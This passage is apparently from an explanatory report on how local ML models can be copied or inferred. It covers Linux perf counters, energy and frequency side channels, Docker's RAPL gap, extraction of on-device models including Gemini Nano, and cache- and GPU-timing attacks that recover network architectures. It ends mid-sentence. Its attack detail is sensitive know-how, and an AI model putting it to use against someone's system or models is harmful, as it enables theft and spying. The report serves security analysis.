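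The table lists what an ordinary program can do on a system with default settings. On Linux, Windows and macOS, an ordinary program is one that runs under the owner's account, outside any sandbox.

| | Linux | Windows | macOS | Android |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's files | Open | Open | Open, except folders that need consent | Own files; shared media with permission |
| Another program's memory | Ubuntu: only programs it started. Fedora: any of the same account | Same account, equal or lower integrity level | Closed for most released programs | Closed |
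| Screen | Open under X11, consent under Wayland | Open | Consent | Consent |
| Precise clock | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Processor load | Open | Open | Open | Closed since Android 8 |
| Hardware event counters | Closed on Debian and Ubuntu, partly open on Fedora | Administrator | Administrator | Closed |
| Processor energy | Administrator | Raw registers need a kernel driver | Administrator for Apple's own tool | Whole-phone battery current |
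| Clock frequency | Open | Open, coarse | Administrator for Apple's own tool | Varies by device |
| NVIDIA event counters | Administrator | Administrator | No current NVIDIA driver | Rarely applicable |

### Can a program count another program's cache misses?

Processors have hardware counters for events such as completed instructions and cache misses (reads that a cache could not serve). A count does not include the addresses involved, so it gives an attacker less detail than a cache attack does, but getting it requires no careful timing. On Linux, programs request counts through the perf_event_open system call, and the perf_event_paranoid setting limits what they may request.

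Linux kernel documentation's *Perf events and tool security* defines the levels up to 2. Distributions have added the higher ones.

| Level | What a program without special rights may count | Who ships it |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Almost everything on the machine | Only by the administrator's choice |
| 0 | Everything a processor core runs, or single processes, including work in the kernel | Only by the administrator's choice |
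| 1 | Single processes, including their work in the kernel | Only by the administrator's choice |
| 2 | Single processes, excluding their work in the kernel | Standard kernel, Fedora |
| 3 | Nothing, on kernels with an added patch | Debian, Android |
| 4 | Nothing (Ubuntu's own level) | Ubuntu |

In *perf/core*, which raised the standard default to 2, Lutomirski was worried about the kernel's secrets, not about one program observing another. Profiling the kernel let any user follow its control flow and dump its registers, which probably made it easy to find the kernel's location in memory.

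Part of Hadad and Guri's attack on users' images relies on cache-miss counts. They assume that an attacker on the same account can read the counters at level 2 or below. This means assuming both that level 2 lets one program count another's cache misses and that users' machines are at level 2.

The documentation doesn't make clear whether the "per-process" monitoring permitted at level 2 covers only a program's own process or anyone's. According to the Linux man page for the *perf_event_open* system call, counting events in another process appears to require a special right called CAP_PERFMON since Linux 5.9, with a ptrace check applying only on older versions. Read literally, this would rule out the attack on any recent system.

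The kernel's code lets a program monitor another process with *perf* if it either has CAP_PERFMON or passes a ptrace check for read access to that process. A comment in the code explains that the ptrace check also requires matching user IDs. Elver (2021) tidied up this permission check without altering its effect.

At level 2, the plug-in can count the chatbot's cache misses if both run under the same account, unless the chatbot has opted out of inspection. The count includes misses from the chatbot's own code but not from work the kernel does for it. If the plug-in runs under a different account, the kernel rejects the request. The plug-in could avoid naming a process by counting everything on a processor core, but that requires a level below 1 or CAP_PERFMON.

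A program under another account can still observe the chatbot indirectly at level 2, because it is allowed to count its own cache misses. If it keeps rereading a block of its own data, the count rises whenever the chatbot pushes that data out of the shared cache. This is a form of Prime+Probe that counts misses instead of timing memory accesses, and it is equally prone to noise from other programs.

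Yama's mode 1 does not stop a program from counting the events of another program under the same account. The kernel distinguishes attaching to a program, which includes reading its memory, from read access, which is enough to count its events. Yama restricts only attaching. On a system with Yama in mode 1 and perf_event_paranoid at 2, the plug-in could therefore count the chatbot's cache misses but not read its memory. The counter attack makes most sense on such a system. Fedora also leaves perf_event_paranoid at 2, but it leaves Yama in mode 0, so the plug-in can read the chatbot's memory directly and does not need the counters.

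The second part of the assumption fails on several major systems. The standard kernel defaults to level 2, according to the copy of the documentation in Sysctl Explorer's *perf_event_paranoid*. But Debian adds level 3 through a patch described in *CAP_PERFMON should override kernel.perf_event_paranoid=3* (Hohe, 2021), and a draft of the kernel documentation (Budankov, 2018) gives that level as the default on Debian and Android. *Provide kernel.perf_event_paranoid sysctl level 3*, the request in Ubuntu's bug tracker, records that Ubuntu adopted a similar patch in 2016. Ubuntu's default configuration stops unprivileged users from using the counters, according to its note on a later kernel flaw.

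Hadad and Guri ran their experiments on Ubuntu 24.04. Its default settings don't let an unprivileged program read the counters at all, so someone must have lowered the level or granted an extra right. Hadad and Guri justify counter access in two different ways. They treat it as a Linux default, which is true of the standard kernel but not of Ubuntu 24.04. They also argue that people who develop and study local models often lower the level to profile their code.

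The argument about developers is plausible, and a fault in Debian and Ubuntu strengthens it. An administrator should be able to leave the level high and give CAP_PERFMON to one trusted profiling tool, but Hohe found that at Debian's level 3 the tool still needed CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a much broader right. Debian closed the bug report in May 2025 while clearing out old bugs, without confirming a fix. Pellizzer (2025), in *CAP_PERFMON insufficient to get perf data*, reported the same fault at Ubuntu's level 4 and proposed a one-line correction. Until a fix reaches their machines, developers have a reason to lower the level for every program at once. An attack that depends on the counters is therefore realistic against some developers' laptops, but not against an unmodified Ubuntu or Debian installation.

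### Counters on the graphics chip

The graphics chip's driver applies its own access rules, so a high perf_event_paranoid level does not by itself limit what programs can learn from the chip. NVIDIA's driver originally let any program read the chip's detailed event counters. In 2018, Naghibijouybari and colleagues showed in *Rendered Insecure* that an ordinary program could use these counters to identify websites and learn something about a neural network running on the same chip. From early 2019, NVIDIA's drivers limited the counters to administrators by default on Windows and Linux. An administrator can reopen them to all users, which is convenient for the same developers who lower perf_event_paranoid.

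Ordinary programs can still get coarse readings of the chip's overall load, memory use and, on many cards, power draw from NVIDIA's driver. According to NVIDIA, each load reading covers between a sixth of a second and a full second, depending on the product. If the chatbot produces 30 tokens a second, one reading covers 5 to 30 of them. The plug-in can detect when the owner is using the chatbot and roughly for how long, but not the individual tokens.

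Intel's newer Linux graphics driver, xe, uses its own copy of the permission check for two of its monitoring functions, and this copy ignores perf_event_paranoid, according to Steele (2026), *complete perf_allow_*, trio and use in drm/xe*. The kernel had not made the shared check available to separately loaded drivers, and Steele's patch does so. The driver's own check may still restrict access to its counters, but an administrator who has raised perf_event_paranoid cannot assume that the setting covers the graphics chip.

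### How Linux closed its energy readings

Intel processors since the Sandy Bridge generation have a power-management feature called Running Average Power Limit (RAPL), which keeps separate running totals of the energy used by, for example, the whole processor package, the cores and the main memory. From kernel version 3.13, Linux published these totals as files that any program could read. Subtracting one reading from the next gives the energy used in between, so a program could record a power trace.

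Gao and colleagues obtained about 1,000 readings a second. At that rate, a 3 GHz processor runs through about three million clock cycles between readings, far too many to pick out a single multiplication.

PLATYPUS, an attack that Lipp and colleagues disclosed in November 2020, got around this with repetition. If a processor repeats the same operation on the same secret value millions of times, a tiny difference in energy per operation adds up to a measurable one. The attacker can then apply the correlation method described above for microcontrollers. According to the survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), PLATYPUS could distinguish different instructions and the Hamming weights of the values they processed. It also recovered encryption keys, according to the review of earlier work in *SleepWalk* (2025).

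Brown, in *powercap*, fixed the flaw in Linux with a short change to the permissions on the energy files, so that only the administrator could read them. Removing the files would have broken legitimate software such as thermald, a background program that uses the readings for power management. The Linux kernel's *ChangeLog 5.9.8* (2020) dates the change to 10 November 2020, the day Ubuntu's *CVE-2020-8694* (2020) made the flaw public.

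Intel also changed the readings themselves. *Uncovering Software-Based Power Side-Channel Attacks on Apple M1/M2 Systems* (2023) describes a filter that adds random noise to the reported energy and adjusts how often the figure updates. The file permission stops a co-resident program from reading the energy figures, but it doesn't stop an administrator who wants to use them to attack an enclave. The noise makes the readings less useful to both.

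Surveys do not always reflect the change. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, from December 2025, describes an attack on AMD processors whose energy readings "can be accessed from unprivileged user space". This is no longer true on a current Linux system with default settings. The 2023 study of Apple's M1 and M2 chips also found that an ordinary program could read power values, in this case from the System Management Controller, which supervises the machine's power and temperature. The study recommended that Apple adopt restrictions like those on RAPL.

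### Energy readings inside Docker containers

The 2020 fix left a gap in containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs and gives it a restricted view of the machine, but shares the machine's kernel. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that a program inside a container run by Docker, the best-known container tool, could still read the energy files, and they used the readings to recover the architectures of neural networks.

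GitHub's */sys/devices/virtual/powercap accessible by default to containers* (2023), the security advisory that followed, explains why. The fix lets only the administrator read the files, but a program in a container often runs as the container's own administrator. The kernel treats the two administrators as the same user unless someone has set up a separate mapping of user accounts. Docker normally limits what a container can do in other ways, such as by making the system files read-only, but that did not help here because the attacker only needs to read them.

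Gao and colleagues reported the problem to Docker on 13 July 2023, and GitHub published the advisory on 30 October. Docker versions 20.10.27, 23.0.8 and 24.0.7 hide the energy files from containers by default. In December 2023, GitHub's *containerd allows RAPL to be accessible to a container* described the same exposure in containerd, a component that runs containers for Docker and other systems.

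The gap gave the plug-in on the laptop little advantage, because the plug-in runs outside any container, under the owner's account. If that account is allowed to start Docker containers without a password, the plug-in can normally use Docker to gain administrator rights over the whole machine, and then it doesn't need energy readings. The gap mattered more on shared servers, where a customer controls a container but not the machine. It could also have mattered on a laptop whose owner had put an untrusted program in a container to keep it away from the chatbot.

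Administrators can also undo the protection by accident. According to the advisory, programs can obtain the same energy readings through the performance-counter system if perf_event_paranoid is below 1. A developer who sets it to 0 or −1 to profile a slow model therefore makes both the energy readings and the cache counters accessible again.

### When ordinary timing replaces a power reading

A program that cannot read the energy files can still observe other effects of power use. Hertzbleed, an attack published in 2022, uses one of them, the time a calculation takes.

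A processor has limits on how much power it may draw. When it reaches one, it lowers its clock frequency until the power falls back within the limit. Some data takes more power to process than other data, for the same reason as on the microcontrollers, so the frequency at which the processor settles can depend on the data. The time for a calculation of N clock cycles at frequency f is

t = N / f

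Suppose a calculation always takes 6 billion cycles (the figures here are invented). The processor runs at 3.00 GHz and finishes in 2.000 seconds when the data needs little power, but settles at 2.97 GHz and takes 2.020 seconds when the data needs more. An observer can tell from the times which data the processor was handling, without access to energy readings or the clock frequency.

Hertzbleed undermined a standard defence against timing attacks. Cryptographers write their programs so that the number of cycles never depends on the secret, and had assumed that the running time wouldn't depend on it either. But the secret can also affect the processor's clock frequency, which changes the running time even when the number of cycles is constant.

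The attack worked over a network against servers running an encryption method called SIKE. The attacker sent specially constructed messages that, depending on the next bit of the secret key, could fill the rest of the calculation with zeros. Calculating with zeros takes less power, so the processor ran faster and the server replied sooner. Recovering a full key took 36 hours with one version of the software and 89 hours with another.

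Several of these conditions limit what a plug-in could do with the effect. The processor must work hard enough to reach a power limit, which a local language model running on the main processor may well do, since it can keep many cores busy for seconds at a time. The attacker also needs hours of measurements of the same secret, which again rules out a prompt that the owner types once. The SIKE attack also depended on an unusual property of SIKE that let a single bit affect a long stretch of the calculation. A single weight among billions would not necessarily have a comparable effect.

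Information about the whole calculation is easier to get, because different kinds of layer load the processor differently for long enough to affect its frequency. Gao and colleagues report recovering architectures about as successfully from frequency readings as from energy readings on an Ubuntu 18.04 server without containers. An ordinary program on that server could read the frequency but not the energy files. Switching off the processor's highest speeds (often called turbo) reduces the effect by keeping the processor further from its power limits, but it also slows the chatbot.

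## When can the machine's owner simply copy the model?

Encryption protects the transcription network only in storage. On an ordinary Linux or Windows laptop, the owner can read the memory where the network runs, so they can let the application decrypt and load it, then save that part of memory.

Encryption on disk therefore only delays an owner. It stops someone who has just the installation file, and it slows down collecting models from thousands of applications, because the collector has to run each one. To keep the weights from the owner permanently, the hardware has to block access to the decrypted copy, which is the purpose of an enclave. Homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, would also protect the weights, but *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls it far from practical for real applications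 because of the added computing time.

Copying is quick once the owner has found the weights. The largest of the four chatbots that Ibrahim and colleagues tested takes up 9.1 GB, so saving it at 1 GB per second would take about nine seconds. By comparison, the electromagnetic attack on the Jetson board needed ten days of recording. The copy is also exact, so it has none of the accumulating errors that Horváth and colleagues describe for physical attacks.

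### The white-box attacker

Researchers in software protection call this kind of owner a white-box attacker, or a man-at-the-end. The second name plays on the man-in-the-middle, who intercepts messages between two parties. A man-at-the-end is one of the parties and holds the device that runs the protected program. This attacker can see every instruction and every value in memory, and can pause the program, change it and run it again, for example with a licence check removed. Makers of copy-protected games and film players have faced such attackers for decades.

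A side-channel attacker sees only a noisy effect of the secret. Batina and colleagues needed 1,000 traces to work out a weight, whereas a white-box attacker reads it from memory.

Since 2002, cryptographers have tried to write encryption programs that hide their key even from a white-box attacker, and other researchers have broken the published designs for AES, the most common cipher. A vendor who managed to hide the key would still have to hide the decrypted weights.

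In machine learning, "white-box" instead describes an attacker who knows a network's architecture and weights and uses them to construct inputs that cause it to make errors. The laptop's owner is a white-box attacker in the software sense from the start, and becomes one in the machine-learning sense after copying the network.

In *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) consider it practical for attackers to watch a network run on their own device. They add that it is a much stronger assumption that attackers can watch another person's live session. Results from attackers' own devices are therefore evidence of what the laptop's owner can do, not of what the plug-in can do.

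### Models in Android applications

Most of the evidence on how often vendors protect their networks comes from phone apps, because researchers can download apps in bulk. For *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores. They searched each package for the names of machine-learning libraries and for likely model files, and found 1,468 apps that ran a network on the phone.

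To decide whether a model file was encrypted, they measured its entropy, which describes how unpredictable its bytes are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the file's bytes that have the value i, one of 256 possible values. H reaches its maximum of 8 when all values are equally common. Encrypted files score very close to 8, while most unencrypted models in one of the Chinese stores scored between 3.5 and 7.5. Sun and colleagues ruled out compressed files, which also score high, then counted any remaining file that scored above 7.99 as encrypted.

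By this measure, 602 of the 1,468 applications (41%) had unprotected models, which anyone could take by unpacking the download. Developers on Google Play protected their models least often, in 26% of applications, compared with 59% and 66% in the two Chinese stores. Another 109 applications contained a machine-learning library but no model, and presumably fetched one after installation, which still puts it on the user's phone.

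Sun and colleagues then tried to recover encrypted models from memory, acting as an attacker who installs an application on their own phone. They used a standard tool for inserting code into a running program and allowed about two hours for each application. For 12 of the 15 recovered models they describe individually, they only had to inspect memory the application was about to release, because it had not erased the decrypted weights.

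The abstract reports a 66% success rate, but the paper's counts, 18 of 29, come to 62%. Both figures cover only applications in which the researchers got the network to run, and the rate changes considerably depending on which applications are included in the total.

| Group | Recovered or affected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Applications whose network ran | 18 of 29 | 62% |
| All applications tried | 18 of 82 | 22% |
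| All applications with encrypted models, counting others that used the same models and protection | 347 of 866 | 40% |

Most of the 53 applications that dropped out before the test did so for reasons unrelated to encryption, such as requiring a phone number from a particular region or a local bank account. These obstacles hardly matter to the owner of the example laptop, who has already paid for the transcription application and uses it. For 11 of the 29, the network ran but the tool did not capture it. Sun and colleagues attribute this to their simple method, which they designed to find a lower limit on what an attacker could do.

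Extra layers of encryption did not help in the cases the researchers examined. A loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive again, but the decrypted models still appeared in memory. The developers of a malware detector left its model readable and encrypted the inputs, hoping that nobody could use the model without knowing what inputs it needed. The researchers recovered the decrypted inputs from the running application.

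*DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an outsider could run an application's network on demand. The tool located the model in an application, identified the code needed to run it, and generated scripts that operated this code inside the application. It succeeded with 1,250 of 1,511 popular applications, or 82.73%. The sample consisted of applications that used machine learning, whether or not they encrypted their models, so this rate does not measure success against encryption. Running a network inside its original application does not require a copy of the weights, but it may be just as useful as a copy if the machine's owner mainly wants to avoid paying.

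### Newer counts

Both studies describe applications that are now several years old. Nayan and colleagues repeated the file search on about 210,000 Android packages from 2020 onwards and found 16,500 models, of which 48.81% were unprotected. Many of the 16,500 were duplicates. Among the roughly 3,000 distinct models, 33.83% were unprotected, and that share had risen over the four years covered.

Their attempt to repeat the memory extraction failed. Only 27 of their distinct models were both encrypted and in a format that Sun and colleagues' tool supported. They tried 10 of these, chosen at random, and recovered no complete, usable model. As before, some applications required a local phone number or bank account, and they could not instrument others. The tool also had trouble detecting where a model began and ended in memory, and developers were moving to formats it did not support. These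 failures show that a published tool becomes outdated quickly, and none of them suggests that the phones' hardware kept the weights hidden.

No count of similar scale from 2025 or 2026 seems to have replaced these figures. *NeuroDeX* (2025), on turning compiled networks back into readable models, still quotes the 41% and 66% from Sun and colleagues, and gives the 66% as a share of all applications that protect their models. Huang and colleagues also rely largely on the older studies to describe theft from files and memory. They call model stealing "far from trivial" because custom encryption and unusual formats make a model hard to identify and extract. Sun and colleagues call their own attack unsophisticated. Both judgements can be right if Huang and colleagues mean stealing from many unfamiliar applications and Sun and colleagues mean an easy application that took them less than an hour.

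The networks in these studies were also small. Sun and colleagues recovered networks of 60 KB to 20 MB, most of which processed faces and identity documents. A language model of several gigabytes is much easier to find in memory, because few other things on a laptop are that large.

### How Apple encrypts models

Apple's Core ML, a system for running networks inside applications, offers stronger protection than most of the Android applications had. *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* (Pastuszak, 2026) traces how this protection works on iPhones. The developer's tools compile the model and encrypt it with AES, using a 128-bit key that goes to Apple's servers. The application contains only the encrypted model, and the phone gets the key from Apple later. According to an answer on Apple's developer forum, *CoreML encrypted model key with limited network access*, the phone gets the key when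 the application loads the model, then stores it locally.

FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, handles both the key and the decryption. Apple has heavily obfuscated this code to make it hard to follow. Pastuszak worked out the general sequence of steps but obtained neither the key nor the decrypted weights.

The weights must become readable after FairPlay decrypts them, when Core ML prepares them for the processor, graphics chip or Neural Engine (Apple's circuit for running networks). Pastuszak attached a debugger to the running application, found where it passes inputs to the network, and called the network with his own inputs. This let him use another developer's encrypted model without decrypting it himself or capturing the readable weights, though only through that application on that device.

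This is the best available example of encryption protecting a model from someone who has the device, though the evidence is one analyst's attempt. The protection also depends on the iPhone's owner not starting out with administrator rights, and on the operating system containing the code that holds the key. An Android developer would have to put that code in the application. On a Mac, the owner is the administrator and can switch off System Integrity Protection, which should make the decrypted weights easier to reach, but Pastuszak's analysis concerns iPhone applications and does not test this. Older Macs may not support the scheme. A developer reports in *Core ML model decryption on Intel chips* that an encrypted model loaded on Macs with Apple's own chips but failed on a 2019 MacBook Air with an Intel chip.

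The analysis may also apply to fewer new applications over time. In 2026 Apple introduced a separate system, *Core AI*, for devices running iOS 27 or macOS 27. Based on developers' discussions, InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple seems to recommend Core AI for neural networks and Core ML for older methods such as decision trees. Pastuszak's findings about FairPlay may not hold for Core AI.

### Gemini Nano in Chrome

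In the clearest public case of a copied desktop model, users copied Gemini Nano from Google's Chrome browser without decrypting anything. Gemini Nano is a small language model whose weights Google does not offer as an open download. Around mid-2024, a user called wave-on-discord posted a copy with a 1.78 GB weights file as *gemini-nano* on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Another post, *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, names a test version of Chrome as its source and shows that the weights were an ordinary file in the user's profile folder. SanFengLee uploaded *gemini-nano-from-chrome* in January 2026.

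Google later confirmed that the large file Chrome had been downloading to people's computers was Gemini Nano, and said it had offered the model in Chrome since 2024 (Android Authority, *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy*, 2026). By then the file had grown to roughly 4 GB, according to Constantinescu's *Google Chrome's 4GB AI download puts Gemini Nano under the microscope*.

The uploader had copied the weights but still did not know everything about how to use them. The description on the first post, *gemini nano extracted from chrome*, says that the model loads in MediaPipe, a public Google toolkit. It first calls the model a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions. In an update, the uploader writes that the model does seem to have some instruction training and is therefore unsure what an accompanying adapter is for.

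The plug-in can open the owner's files, so it too could have copied Gemini Nano without administrator rights or a side channel. Whether another program on the same computer can take a closed model therefore depends partly on where the vendor stores the file.

Some leaks from operating systems expose only prompts, the written instructions given to a model, and not the model itself. Willison (2024) discusses the prompts built into Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. They include the request "Do not hallucinate." These prompts reveal how Apple uses the network, but nobody could rebuild its weights from them.

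### Obfuscation, licences and watermarks

A vendor can make a copied network harder to understand. ModelObfuscator, one of the tools Huang and colleagues review, renames a network's parts, hides its parameters inside custom code, and adds layers and connections only to mislead. Later work by the same research group found weaknesses in the tool, and *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) also reports that analyzing the application's code defeats it.

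Sun and colleagues point out a more basic limit of obfuscation, which is that the machine's owner can run a network without understanding it. If an application uses an obfuscated network to turn recordings into text, the owner can do the same by copying the network together with the code that runs it. Obfuscation is more effective against a competitor who wants to learn from the architecture or train the network further.

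Converting a network to a phone format also does little to protect it. TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for phones, leaves out the functions for calculating gradients, which show how the output changes when an input or weight changes. The most effective ways of fooling a network need gradients. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, took 244 such models from Android applications and tried to convert them back. Existing tools converted only 16, mostly because they could not handle the phone format's data types and operations. After fixing these incompatibilities, the researchers converted 92.6%. Attacks built on the converted models fooled the originals 89% of the time, compared with 10% for attacks built on similar public models.

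Some vendors compile the whole network into an executable program, leaving no separate model file. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a tool called REDLC that reconstructed 18 common networks from such programs with 99% accuracy. An unusual architecture might be harder to recover.

Vendors also tie a network to a secret. MMGuard, which Nayan and colleagues describe, adds an input to the network, and the network gives wrong answers unless that input receives a secret token. This defeats someone who copies only the model file. But the legitimate application has to supply the token each time, so a white-box attacker can read it from memory.

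Licence checks have the same weakness when they run on the owner's machine. Sun and colleagues found that some suppliers' software checked a licence before decrypting the model, but that application developers shipped the licence file unprotected. They counted 60 cases of different companies using the same licence, and regard this as a sign of illegal use. In one case, 12 companies shared a licence. An offline licence from Face++, a Chinese supplier of face-recognition software, cost between $50,000 and $200,000 a year at the time. Online licences are harder to share unnoticed, because the supplier can count the devices using them.

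Licence terms give the vendor grounds to sue but do not prevent copying. To sue, the vendor has to notice the copy and show where it came from. A watermark can help show the copy's origin. The vendor gives the network an unusual, secret behaviour, such as a fixed wrong answer to certain inputs, and later tests whether a suspect network behaves the same way. *THEMIS* (2025) proposes watermarking for networks already in use on phones. Sun and colleagues note that retraining a stolen network can make its origin harder to recognise. Licence terms and watermarks are more useful against a company selling a product based on a stolen network than against an owner who uses a copy at home, because the vendor will probably never notice the home copy.

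### The chatbot and the transcription network

The open-weight chatbot's architecture and weights are already public, so an attack that recovers them reveals nothing new, although the licence may restrict what people do with the model.

The transcription network is secret, but the owner of a Linux or Windows laptop without an enclave can copy it from the laptop's memory. The owner must then recognise the format and find out how the application prepares sound for the network, and the code for both is on the same machine. This may take a skilled person some time, but it needs doing only once because that person can post the result for everyone else, as happened with Gemini Nano.

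If the laptop is a Mac and the vendor uses Core ML encryption, copying the model is harder, and Pastuszak's work suggests that calling the network through the application would be easier than extracting its weights. Cache timings or energy readings would not be the natural place to start in any of these cases. An owner has a reason to use them only when the vendor runs the network inside hardware that the administrator cannot read.

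## What can a co-resident program learn about the model?

The machine's owner can usually copy the transcription network from memory, but the plug-in often cannot. On a default Ubuntu laptop, the plug-in can read neither the application's memory nor its cache-miss counts. It can still measure time, and since 2018 researchers have used timing and telemetry to work out the architectures of networks running in other programs. They have recovered much less about the weights.

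### Why the architecture leaks more readily

Networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying a matrix of m rows and k columns by one of k rows and n columns takes m × k × n individual multiplications. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 500 neurons needs 500,000 multiplications for each item it processes, and doubling the neurons doubles that number. An observer with a good clock can notice that the larger layer runs longer and repeats the inner steps of the multiplication routine more often.

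When a weight changes from 0.3 to 0.7, the processor still performs the same operations in the same order. The probe attacks on microcontrollers could detect such a difference, but the plug-in's readings are too slow. Software can observe weights mainly where the hardware or the program treats some values differently, for instance by finishing early when a number is zero.

### Counting blocks through the cache

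*Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced DeepRecon, an attack in which a program uses the cache to watch which functions of a shared machine-learning framework the victim calls. A call to the convolution function, for example, indicates a convolutional layer. The attacker doesn't need to query the network. In *Cache Telepathy* (2020), Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas write that DeepRecon reveals the number and types of layers, but not details such as the number of neurons or the size of the filters. They set out to recover those details.

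The attack relies on how software libraries multiply large matrices. A library cuts the matrices into blocks small enough to stay in the cache, because repeatedly fetching the same numbers from main memory would be slow. The first target was OpenBLAS, a free library whose block sizes are in its public source code. On the test machine, OpenBLAS split the matrix dimension m into blocks of 512, k into blocks of 256, and n into blocks of 16,384, which it subdivided into strips of 24.

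Before multiplying, OpenBLAS copies the numbers it needs into a buffer. One copying routine runs once for each block of m, and another runs once for each strip of n. Yan and colleagues used Flush+Reload to check one line of code in each routine every 2,000 clock cycles. In one of their traces, the m routine ran once, then the n routine ran 11 times, and then the m routine ran twice more.

These counts narrow the possible dimensions of the matrices. Three blocks of m mean that m is more than 2 × 512 and at most 3 × 512, so it lies between 1,025 and 1,536. If n fits in a single block of 16,384, then 11 strips mean that n is more than 10 × 24 and at most 11 × 24, so it lies between 241 and 264.

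In a convolutional layer, n is the number of filters and m is the number of positions in the output image. Designers often choose a multiple of 64 for the number of filters, and 256 is the only one in this range. If the output image is square, it must be between 33 and 39 pixels wide, because 32 × 32 gives too few positions (1,024) and 40 × 40 gives too many (1,600). If the trace came from a convolutional layer with 256 filters and a square output, the two counts would leave seven possible sizes.

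Timing can narrow m further, because OpenBLAS divides whatever remains at the end equally between the last two blocks. Suppose a larger layer uses five blocks of m, and each of the last two takes three quarters as long as a full one. Then

m = 3 × 512 + 2 × 0.75 × 512 = 2,304

which corresponds to an output image of 48 × 48 pixels.

The remaining dimension, k, is the number of weights in each filter, which equals the number of input channels times the filter's width squared. For one layer of ResNet-50, a well-known image network, Yan and colleagues could only narrow k to between 68 and 384. They had measured about 118 channels coming from the previous layer. A filter one pixel wide would therefore have about 118 weights and one two pixels wide about 472, so only a width of one pixel fitted the range.

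They applied the method to ResNet-50 and to VGG-16, an older image network. They also attacked Intel's closed-source library, MKL, after working out its block sizes by experiment. The table shows how many candidate architectures remained, counting only the distinct layers or modules of each network.

| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.4 × 10¹² | 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| OpenBLAS, Flush+Reload | 16 | 512 |
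| OpenBLAS, Prime+Probe | 16 | 512 |
| MKL, Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
| MKL, Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

An attacker who wants a working copy must still train the remaining candidates and compare them with the original. Yan and colleagues assumed that training each candidate would take two days on a graphics chip, at about $3 an hour. Training the 16 candidates for VGG-16 would then cost about $2,000, and training the 512 for ResNet-50 would cost about $74,000.

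The method can't determine m or k exactly when they are no more than twice the block size, and MKL handles small matrices with a different routine, which explains the huge number in the last row. A chatbot poses the same problem because it produces one token at a time. One dimension of its multiplications is therefore usually 1, and programs commonly have a separate routine for that case. The tested networks ran on a single processor thread, but a local language model normally uses several, and their calls to the same routine would overlap in the trace.

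Liu and Srivastava (2020) designed an attack, GANRED, that is meant to work without studying the library's code. It uses Prime+Probe, so it also works without shared memory. They report that it identifies the network's exact structure instead of a list of candidates, and that the effort grows linearly with the number of layers.

Changing the library would be a poor defence against such attacks. Yan and colleagues reject multiplying without blocks because it would use the cache very poorly, and they found that milder changes would make an attack only slightly harder. Dividing the last-level cache between programs is more effective. Intel's Cache Allocation Technology can do this, though mainly on server processors, and each program then has less cache. Yan and colleagues expect proposed redesigns of the cache to reduce performance moderately.

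### Reading layers from energy use and clock frequency

A program can also recover a model's architecture without studying the victim's library, by learning what each kind of layer looks like in a trace. DeepTheft, a 2023 attack by Gao and colleagues, does this with the processor's energy readings, taken about 1,000 times a second. One neural network divides the trace into layers and labels each one, and seven others estimate the layers' settings.

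The most difficult settings to estimate were the number of filters in a convolutional layer and the number of outputs in a fully connected one, because both can take many values. Gao and colleagues estimated the amount of computation instead, which is roughly proportional to the length of the layer's part of the trace. For a convolutional layer it is

O = C_in × K² × C_out × H × W × b

where C_in is the number of input channels, K the filter width, C_out the number of filters, H and W the height and width of the output image, and b the number of images processed together. Suppose the attacker already knows that there are 64 input channels, filters 3 pixels wide, an output of 56 × 56 pixels and 128 images. If the trace suggests 31 billion operations, then C_out is about 134. DeepTheft rounds this to the nearest power of two, which is 128.

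The researchers trained the system on 50,000 traces from 10,000 architectures and tested it on 5,760 traces from 1,152 others. It recovered the sequence of layers with 99.75% accuracy. Accuracy was based on the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct each sequence, so one wrong layer in a network of 100 lowers that network's score by about one percentage point. The system's predictions of the layers' settings had an average F1 score of 99.60%. F1 combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its answers that are correct.

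The test conditions favoured the attack. Gao and colleagues recorded the training and test traces on the same machine, and the test networks came from the same families as the training networks. Rounding filter counts to a power of two worked because the networks followed that convention, but a layer with 96 filters would come out as 128. The networks also processed 64 to 256 images at a time. A layer that takes 64 milliseconds for 64 images takes roughly 1 millisecond for one, long enough for only a single reading. Even with large batches, some fully connected layers yielded only one or two readings.

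The energy version of the attack depended on Docker letting containers read the energy files, but an update now blocks that access with little downside. The plug-in would have to use clock frequency instead. Gao and colleagues used clock frequency to recover the sequence of layers with 99.04% accuracy. An administrator could restrict the frequency files too, but a program can still estimate the frequency by timing a calculation of known length. Switching off turbo would weaken the signal but slow the chatbot.

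In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?*, a survey of attacks that use heat and related readings, Aaryan and Zhou (2026) point out that graphics-chip power often remains readable after an administrator has locked the energy files. However, they give a maximum rate of tens of queries per second for the graphics chip, which is far too slow to follow individual layers as DeepTheft does.

### Taking turns on the graphics chip

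Many laptops do the heavy computation on the graphics chip, so the main processor's caches and frequency reveal less about it. In 2026, Kim, Lim and colleagues found a leak in how NVIDIA chips divide their time between programs (*TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*). By default, the chip runs one program for a short period, called a time slice, and then switches to the next. On the three graphics cards they tested, a slice lasted at most about 2 milliseconds and ended sooner if the program had less work to do.

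The attacking program asks the chip to run an empty loop lasting 2.5 milliseconds. This doesn't fit in one slice, so the chip interrupts the loop, gives the victim a turn and then finishes the loop. The attacker measures the total time. If the victim's turn lasts 0.5 milliseconds, the total is about

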